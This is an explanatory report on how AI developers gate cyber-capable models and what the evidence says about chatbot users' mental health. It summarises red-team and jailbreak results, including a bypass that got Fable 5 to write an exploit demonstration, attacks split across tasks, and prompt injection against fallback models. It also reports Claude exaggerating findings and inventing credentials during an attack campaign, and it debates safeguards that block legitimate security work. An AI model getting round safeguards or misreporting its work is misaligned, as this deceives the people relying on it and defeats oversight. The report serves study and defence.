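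In August, Daybreak Blue removed the system-level blocks around GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving only the model's own refusals. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, starting with a small group of organisations and full production safeguards. It wrote that monitoring and the ban on the highest-risk help still apply under trusted access. Before the release, OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

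In November OpenAI added a version of Astra for security research. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model that finds and validates exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. It is available only through Daybreak Red, and at first only to selected customers. By default, API requests must come from approved networks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*), so a stolen password would be of little use to an attacker elsewhere. OpenAI planned to admit all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. It was also giving more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

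Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a much smaller group. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists large technology and security companies among the launch partners, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. When Anthropic later expanded the project, it said it planned further expansions in the United States and abroad, giving priority to more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

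Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which at first reduced the safeguards only on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two schemes into one programme with three levels, and security teams apply for the level that suits their work. Every level includes Mythos 5.1 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models, with fewer blocks than the public versions. Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

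| Access | Who can use it | What it allows | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, standard | General public | Programming and some dual-use security work | Large-scale vulnerability research and exploit chains |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Finding flaws, proving them and testing patches | Most advanced offensive requests |
| Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers and testers | Specialised models for exploit development and simulated attacks | The highest-risk help and work outside the approved scope |
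| Fable 5 | General public | General work with the full model | Offensive cyber tasks, which go to Opus 4.8 |
| Cyber Verification Program | Qualifying security professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks | Depends on the level of access |

Anthropic said in June that it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, Axios reported. In August the two were still working to extend access to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages too. It published a first system card while the models were in preview and promised an updated version for general availability.

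According to Riley, Google also gave vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon before other users when it launched the model in September 2026.

### Giving defenders the results without the model

Vetting every hospital or small software company would take a long time, so Anthropic shares the results of Mythos 5's work with some customers without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less control.

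Claude Security, a tool for business customers, uses Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code that the customer chooses. The customer receives a list of findings, each with a type, severity rating, confidence level and suggested fix. Nobody can use the scan to ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Help with repairs comes from the models the customer already has access to, and a person must approve every patch.

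A list of flaws in someone else's code is also useful to an attacker. Limiting the tool to source code helps, because a company usually has the source of its own products, while an outsider often has only the compiled program and would need to reverse-engineer it. But having the source doesn't prove ownership, since anyone can download open-source software. Testing compiled programs is riskier because many attackers start from them. Anthropic included this testing among the tasks it expected of its vetted Glasswing partners.

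Security companies can offer the same kind of indirect access. Anthropic is working with partners to run Mythos 5 inside their products, where it performs a fixed task and returns only the intended result. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar scheme, which lets approved partners use Daybreak models in their products and services. Both schemes shift some of the responsibility for preventing misuse to the partner. A badly designed product could let its users send the model instructions it was never meant to receive.

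### The case for a head start

Both companies justify these programmes by arguing that defenders should get new cyber abilities before attackers do. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. The argument depends on the assumption that other developers will soon match today's best models and that some will not restrict access. If so, withholding the models from everyone would waste time that defenders could use to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

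Mythos Preview discovered a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found an old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic reported both to the maintainers, who fixed them. More recently, an early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Riley reports that Mozilla has fixed many of them.

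These discoveries prove that the models are useful to defenders, but not that defenders needed exclusive access, since Epoch AI questions how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Its skill at exploiting flaws is the stronger reason to restrict access, because that is the ability defenders most want to keep from attackers while fixing the flaws.

The head start may also be short. If AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between early August and early November 2026. Defenders have to both find and fix the flaws in that time.

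Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In a project called Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits search open-source software for flaws and help to repair them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings across 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. The accepted patches equal about a quarter of the findings, but the share of real flaws fixed may be higher, because some findings may be false alarms and one patch can fix several flaws. Checking each report also takes time, and volunteers maintain many of these projects.

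Both companies are therefore paying for repairs as well as searches. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, partly to automate scanning and patching. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. Local governments, community banks, operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register for it. Without such help, the head start would go mainly to large companies that already have good security teams.

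Vulnerabilities remain dangerous to organisations that are slow to update, even after a patch is released. A programme that finds hundreds of zero-days will turn them into hundreds of N-days, and a model that writes exploits well can shorten the time attackers need to use them. Restricting the most capable models gives those organisations more time to update, provided that attackers cannot get past the safeguards on the public versions.

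## How well do the cyber safeguards hold, and what do they cost defenders?

An attacker using a public model first has to get past the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested these with a fixed set of hostile cyber prompts, without the classifiers and other safeguards that normally surround the product. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance.

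Part of the gap arises because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. Neither percentage estimates how often a model refuses hostile requests in ordinary use. Cyber was also Astra's weakest area, behind biology and violence, where it refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the hostile prompts.

### Ten attempts instead of one

An attacker who is refused can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance that Astra would refuse ten in a row would be 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%. For Sol it would be 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%. On average, an attacker would need about 12 attempts to get past Astra and two or three to get past Sol. Repetition also magnifies small errors in the measured rate. Across Astra's confidence interval, the chance of ten straight refusals runs from 29% to 56%.

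Real attempts are not independent. If Astra always complied with 8.5% of the prompts and always refused the others, sending the same prompt ten times would not help an attacker, and the chance of ten refusals would stay at 91.5%. But attackers also learn from each refusal, so their tenth attempt may be much better than their first. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that adapt during a conversation, and it counts the model as successful only if every attempt fails. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in its training.

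Further safeguards can greatly change these odds. If a classifier caught nine out of ten harmful replies that Astra failed to refuse, and its mistakes were unrelated to Astra's, each attempt would succeed 0.85% of the time, and all ten attempts would fail 92% of the time. The classifier may catch fewer replies when the attacker is skilled, and its mistakes may overlap with Astra's. But repeated attempts make an account look suspicious, so an attacker may not get to make ten.

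### What red-teamers found in Astra

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's red-teamers tried known jailbreaks, and systematic variations of them, on Astra with its safeguards in place. None led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench. But when the red-teamers looked for new techniques, they found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

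One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one A100-class chip for almost 23 years. This counts only the computing done by the model under attack. OpenAI's red-teamers could also read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, so an outsider would probably have to work harder to find the same weaknesses. Still, the search found new jailbreaks, and it may not have found them all. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, which work for many different forbidden requests.

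Four private firms also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI helped them look for weak points by telling them which safeguard had blocked each request. Some jailbreaks make the model much less capable, and one counts as severe only if it unlocks help that OpenAI's policy forbids without causing such a loss. The firms could therefore have found lesser jailbreaks. OpenAI measures this loss with ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in one browser component, so the firms' result is less informative about the zero-day attacks behind Astra's Critical rating.

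### What red-teamers found in Fable

Anthropic ran a public contest with the security company Gray Swan, paying people who could break safeguards on Opus 4.8 similar to those on Fable 5. By 5 June 2026 the contest had received about 100,000 attempts. Anthropic reports that participants found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. However, participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

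Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could backtrack after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5 and 57% against Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 result also matters because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to that model. SC Media quotes Anthropic's caution that the tasks were mostly simple and did not represent real cyber work.

UK AISI tested the final version of Fable 5's safeguards, and within a few hours its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods during a short test. It was still testing when Anthropic released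 the model.

AISI's progress roughly fits Anthropic's expectation that the safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That would stop most casual attackers, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could keep attacking for weeks. Anthropic therefore also relies on noticing a jailbreak and fixing the safeguards before anyone can use it widely.

Fable 5.1 resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The testing firm 10a Labs sent it more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything that could be turned into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics and got useful information on two of the dual-use topics. Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

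### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

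Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. All eight of the other models it had tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, the release of new frontier models would essentially stop. Anthropic also suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

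The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also gives the reported success rate of over 99%, which applies only to that technique. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view carries weight because it could test the safeguards itself, but this account of its view comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

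Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale from 0 to 4. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 overall, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the Amazon technique would probably get 0 or close to it.

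A shared scale for jailbreak severity could prevent another suspension over a minor flaw. But it would also let developers describe a failure of their safeguards as unimportant, and Anthropic is proposing the rules for grading its own product. The draft partly guards against this by letting reviewers raise a jailbreak's calculated severity but not lower it.

### Split work and stolen identities

Tests on single requests can miss an attacker who divides the work. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete exploit from that model alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's policy allowed. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. All the tasks involved publicly documented vulnerabilities, and Anthropic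 expects weaker models could have achieved similar results on their own.

These sessions are weak evidence that Fable 5.1 adds much to an attack, but they show a limit on what any one developer can see. Fable 5.1 never received the overall goal, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated it. Even the 30 days of traffic that Anthropic keeps would cover only the part of the work that went through Anthropic.

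In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. A group attacking computer systems could also spread its requests across many accounts.

An attacker may gain more from stealing a vetted user's identity than from opening new accounts, because Astra completes most requests for proof-of-concept exploits with Daybreak Blue and very few without it. A thief with a Daybreak Blue account would still get little help with the most advanced requests. The security keys that individual members must use make theft harder, but they do not prevent a vetted person from misusing their own access.

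### Attackers who used commercial models

Threat reports describe only the attackers that developers caught, so they can't be used to count the ones developers missed. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, choose which data to take and write extortion demands, some for more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical evidence with the authorities, but only after the attacker had stolen the data.

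In September 2025, Anthropic detected a more automated campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, informed affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Claude also hampered the attackers by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing login details that did not work.

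In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI found that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Since February 2024, the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, which were involved in scams and influence operations as well as cyberattacks.

All these attacks predate Mythos Preview, Astra and the stricter safeguards of 2026, so they do not test the current system. They do show that a developer can detect and limit an attack in progress, although in both of Anthropic's hacking cases the attackers had already breached some victims. Detection after the fact would help much less against an exploit that spreads by itself.

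### Models without these controls

None of these safeguards apply to open-weight models. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. If that held for Fable 5, an open-weight model would match its underlying ability between October 2026 and January 2027.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed no full exploits on ExploitBench in July, so the gap may be wider in exploit development, the skill that developers most want to restrict. But Kimi K3 could still attack a small, weakly defended network, and attackers who need only that much help have little reason to spend days looking for a jailbreak in Fable or Astra.

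Safeguards on closed models therefore protect against abilities that open models do not yet have, and they lose value as open models improve. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw.

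Developers should relax some restrictions as the abilities they restrict become common, or defenders will keep losing time for little benefit. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 partly does this. It aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, so it should block less work as those models improve.

### What false alarms cost

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure includes the classifiers for biology, chemistry and distillation, so the share due to cybersecurity was smaller. But the average covers all users, including people who never wrote code, and a security engineer will set off the cyber classifier much more often than someone drafting letters.

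Anthropic chose these broad safeguards deliberately, and the classifier it added to end the June suspension flagged even more ordinary coding and debugging.

Cyber safeguards also reduce performance on work unrelated to security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Anthropic attributes this 5.1-point gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks have no cyber content. Each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the true gap could be noticeably smaller or larger.

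Long tasks are especially likely to be interrupted because they give the classifier many chances to make a mistake. Anthropic ran teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, in which they rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. A weaker model took over for at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but for fewer than 1% of all turns. If the classifier raised a false alarm on 0.5% of turns, for example, a 250-turn run would have a 71% chance of at least one. Working from compiled programs may also trigger the classifier unusually often, since attackers do it too.

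Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than the less capable Opus 5. It also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocks such searches in compiled programs. This generally favours defenders, but it does not help those who need to check a supplier's product and have only the compiled version.

Switching models to guard against malicious users can leave honest users less protected against malicious websites. An AI agent may come across hidden instructions in a web page or document that are meant to take control of it, and older models are often easier to fool. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack of this kind hit a fallback model rather than Fable 5.1 itself. In a separate browsing test, 21 of 29 successful attacks did.

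With Astra, a defender's losses depend mainly on whether OpenAI has approved them. OpenAI compared how often its models completed legitimate security tasks with standard access and with Daybreak Blue:

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

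With Daybreak Blue, both models completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Without it, Astra gives defenders almost no help in proving that a flaw is exploitable, which is often how they persuade others to fix it quickly. OpenAI warned before the release that its safety checks could also slow, pause or stop work with no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue. OpenAI says the task stops on some other products, including its API.

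### The dispute over gated access

Security professionals object that the restrictions cover much of their ordinary work. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block includes exploit development, penetration testing (a client pays someone to try to break into its systems) and bug bounties (companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws). Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad.

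Anthropic replies that whether this work is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission, so it intends to block the work until it can better ensure that only people it knows to be trustworthy have access. OpenAI similarly concedes that action against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" that may catch valuable defensive work. Both companies offer access for vetted users as the remedy, and Anthropic had expanded its programme for security organisations by November.

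The blogger thezvi defends the strict safeguards in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic would not have given the public an unrestricted Mythos 5, so the realistic alternative was to use Opus 4.8 all the time instead of in about 5% of cases. This argument works well for most users, who get a better model and can still choose the old one. It is less satisfying for a penetration tester, who may be sent back to Opus 4.8 for most of a working day while paying Fable's higher price.

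Critics also want companies to be more open about what the safeguards do. After Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo describes the switching as quiet, but Anthropic says it notifies users whenever a request is blocked and had announced that false alarms would increase. Anthropic addressed part of the criticism in September by publishing the Terminal-Bench scores of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together.

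Vetting works best for established security teams, which can prove who they are and what they are authorised to test. It is harder to pass for a freelance bug hunter, or for a volunteer who maintains important software in a country where OpenAI restricts access. Attackers in that country can download an open-weight model without approval. The developers' subsidies and offers of individual access reduce this disadvantage, but only for defenders who know about them, apply and are accepted.

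## How many chatbot users are in distress, and does heavy use cause it?

To estimate how many users are suicidal or losing touch with reality, a developer has to look for signs of distress in real conversations, whereas OpenAI can test how well GPT-6 Astra attacks software without looking at any. The resulting counts of distressed users are rough, and even a perfect count wouldn't show whether the chatbot had contributed to the distress.

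### OpenAI's estimates

When OpenAI announced the update to GPT-5 in October 2025, it also estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
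|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Of the two suicide figures, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

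The three groups overlap, because one person can be both suicidal and strongly attached to the chatbot. Their combined total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap completely, to almost 3 million, if they do not overlap at all. OpenAI does not estimate the overlap, so nobody outside the company can calculate a reliable total.

Some press accounts blurred the categories. City AM's *ChatGPT* reported that 0.15% of users had "routine suicidal thoughts, or emotional overreliance", which merges two groups of 0.15% each and describes signs of suicidal planning as routine thoughts. The Australian Psychological Society's headline, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, roughly fits the suicide category alone. In all three categories, OpenAI counted people whose messages contained possible signs, not people with a diagnosis.

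The weekly share also should not be compared with yearly rates of mental illness in the general population. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total is somewhere between 560,000, if they are the same people every week, and about 29 million, if they are different people every week.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. A higher figure in a later report would not necessarily mean that users' mental health had got worse.

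### Why rare conditions are hard to count

OpenAI first writes a detailed guide to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, and outside clinicians review it. An automated system then looks for those signs, since nobody could read the conversations of 800 million people. The system misses some people who are in distress and flags some who are not. Recall is the share of real cases it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall.

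When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would catch 63 of the 70 real cases and wrongly flag about 999 other people. Only about 6% of its 1,062 alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.06% of users without these signs.

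A developer that counted every flagged user would conclude that 1.06% of users were in trouble, 15 times the true share. It can correct this estimate if it knows how often the detector is wrong. If *f* is the share of users flagged, the true share is (*f* − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), which gives 0.07% here.

The correction works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the real rate were 0.95% instead of 1%, the same number of alarms would mean that 0.13% of users were in trouble, and if it were 1.05%, that share would be 0.014%. At 800 million users, those shares are about a million people and about 110,000. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take roughly 150,000 carefully checked cases of people who are well.

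These error rates are invented, and the company's announcement does not give the real ones. OpenAI's system may be much more accurate, and a developer can check flagged conversations a second time to remove false alarms. But the example shows why OpenAI says small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures.

A second check does not catch people the system never flags. Someone in a psychotic episode may use ChatGPT only for recipes, and someone planning suicide may not mention it. The estimates therefore measure the distress users reveal to ChatGPT, which could be more or less than they actually have.

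### Distressed users and harmful chatbots

Even an exact count of distressed users would not show whether chatbots worsen people's mental health. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell.

The World Health Organization counts more than 700,000 suicides a year, or roughly 9 for every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of these people would probably have talked to it shortly before. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year, but either change would be almost impossible to see in the total.

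When heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, loneliness may lead to heavy use or result from it, or something else, such as a divorce, may explain both. Researchers can separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot use, since the groups should then be alike in every other way. They cannot ethically assign anyone to a chatbot that encourages delusions, so trials have tested much milder differences.

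### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial of this kind in March 2025. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a subject (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the participant liked), which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

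Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences). After four weeks, they were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues could not attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every group used it. The holidays or the time of year might explain both.

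The random assignment does allow comparisons between the groups. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either of the two voices had less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who used text. Being assigned personal topics made people lonelier but less dependent than choosing their own topics. All these differences were very small, between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales that run from 1 to 4 or 5.

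Adjusting for time spent makes these comparisons less reliable than they look. Participants given the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Six minutes a day was therefore typical for a voice user, but a text user who reached it was unusually keen. Comparing the two reintroduces some of the differences between people that random assignment had removed.

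The results on heavy use are only correlational, because participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT. Those who spent more time were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and had more emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial scores, so the difference is not just that heavy users started out lonelier. But a person whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. Initial loneliness also predicted final loneliness far better than time with ChatGPT did.

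One randomised result is slight evidence against the idea that extra time with a chatbot is harmful in itself. The engaging voice made people talk about 40% longer than text did, but OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with MIT, reports that it did not lead to worse outcomes. If every extra minute did harm, the voice group should have done worse, unless some other effect of the voice made up for it. However, the difference was less than two minutes a day, so we can infer little from it about people who talk for hours.

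### The heaviest users

Harm may be concentrated in a small group of users and so be hidden in averages. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) divided the trial's participants into ten equal groups by total time using the chatbot. By the end of the trial, the groups with the longest use socialised less and had become more dependent on the chatbot. Participants in the top tenth had most often been assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic.

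Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use by running automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. They compared randomly chosen users of voice mode with heavy users, who had been among the 1,000 most active in voice mode on at least one day.

Emotional conversation was rare even among roughly 6,000 of these heavy users. Most of them almost never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most heavy users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, but a small group's became more emotional. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these users' lives had caused the change.

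More than 4,000 users also answered a survey. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations than those who did not, and the chatbot used pet names with them more often. This could be because the chatbot encourages attachment or because it copies the tone of affectionate users.

### What a short trial can miss

Nobody in the trial used ChatGPT nearly as much as the people in the most worrying reports. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The researchers also excluded people under 18, although several lawsuits concern teenagers.

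Rare harms are almost impossible to detect in a group of this size. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 981 would contain, on average, fewer than one such person, so a chatbot could double the risk of psychosis without changing the trial's results.

Many participants also dropped out. Of the 2,539 people OpenAI and MIT recruited, 981 finished. The trial would understate the harm if people who felt worse were more likely to leave, and overstate the attachment if people who found ChatGPT useless were more likely to leave.

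### Trials of warmer chatbots

Later trials had better comparison groups. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and UK AISI asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation that month, which comes close to a group without a chatbot.

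They also changed the chatbot's personality by adjusting the model's activations. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if it cared about the relationship. The coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned people to the versions, so differences between the groups are good evidence of warmth's effects.

The warmer versions made people more attached. On 100-point scales, they added 6 points to participants' sadness when conversations ended and 10 points to their sense of being understood. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot, because people reacted less well to an extremely warm one. Talking about emotional subjects instead of politics increased reliance on the chatbot by almost 9 points.

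Participants enjoyed the warm versions less over time. They found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same month. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it, as in addiction.

Participants showed no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health after four weeks. This result is disappointing for companies that promote chatbots as a remedy for loneliness, but it is not evidence of harm. Feeling a little sad when a conversation ends is also much milder than emotional reliance.

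A smaller trial found less reason for concern. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises Guingrich and Graziano's experiment, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loniness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the experiment, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect in either direction, but it suggests that a companion chatbot is not addictive for most people.

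### Evidence of benefit

The clearest benefits are short-term. AI companions can relieve loneliness in the moment because they are always available and leave people feeling heard, according to a review of earlier research in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026). The same review warns that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, especially for people who already have little support. The same person may feel better after each conversation and still see less of other people over the months.

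According to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), users of companion chatbots also say they use them to practise for difficult conversations with people. This might help shy people make friends, or they might talk to the chatbot instead of trying to.

Chatbots built for treatment have shown larger effects. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, or were at risk of them. They reported in 2025 that symptoms improved more over four weeks among people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list. Clinicians helped to design Therabot and staff monitored its conversations, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT or to a commercial companion. It still shows that conversation with a language model can help people who are unwell, and that benefit would be lost if a developer cut off every distressed user.

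### Loneliness outside the laboratory

Studies of people who already use companions cover longer and heavier use than the trials, but they cannot establish cause as firmly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed the same users twice and found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The two surveys at least establish whether the companionship or the lower wellbeing came first. But a person who is becoming depressed may withdraw from friends and keep using a companion because of the depression.

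*Disrupted Companionship* describes further evidence on both sides. One study compared companion users with similar non-users and found that the users expressed several kinds of distress more often in their writing. In another, people with few offline friends were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, and this use was associated with lower wellbeing. The second result suggests that the link exists at least partly because lonely people seek out chatbots.

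In November 2026, the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not determine what explained the link.

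The survey offers little evidence that young people are replacing their friends with chatbots. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most of those with an AI companion gave the relationship a medium rating, though almost half of such users in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Young people without a trusted adult outside the family were the most likely to have no close friendships of any kind, a problem that changes to chatbots would not fix.

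### Conversations that distort beliefs

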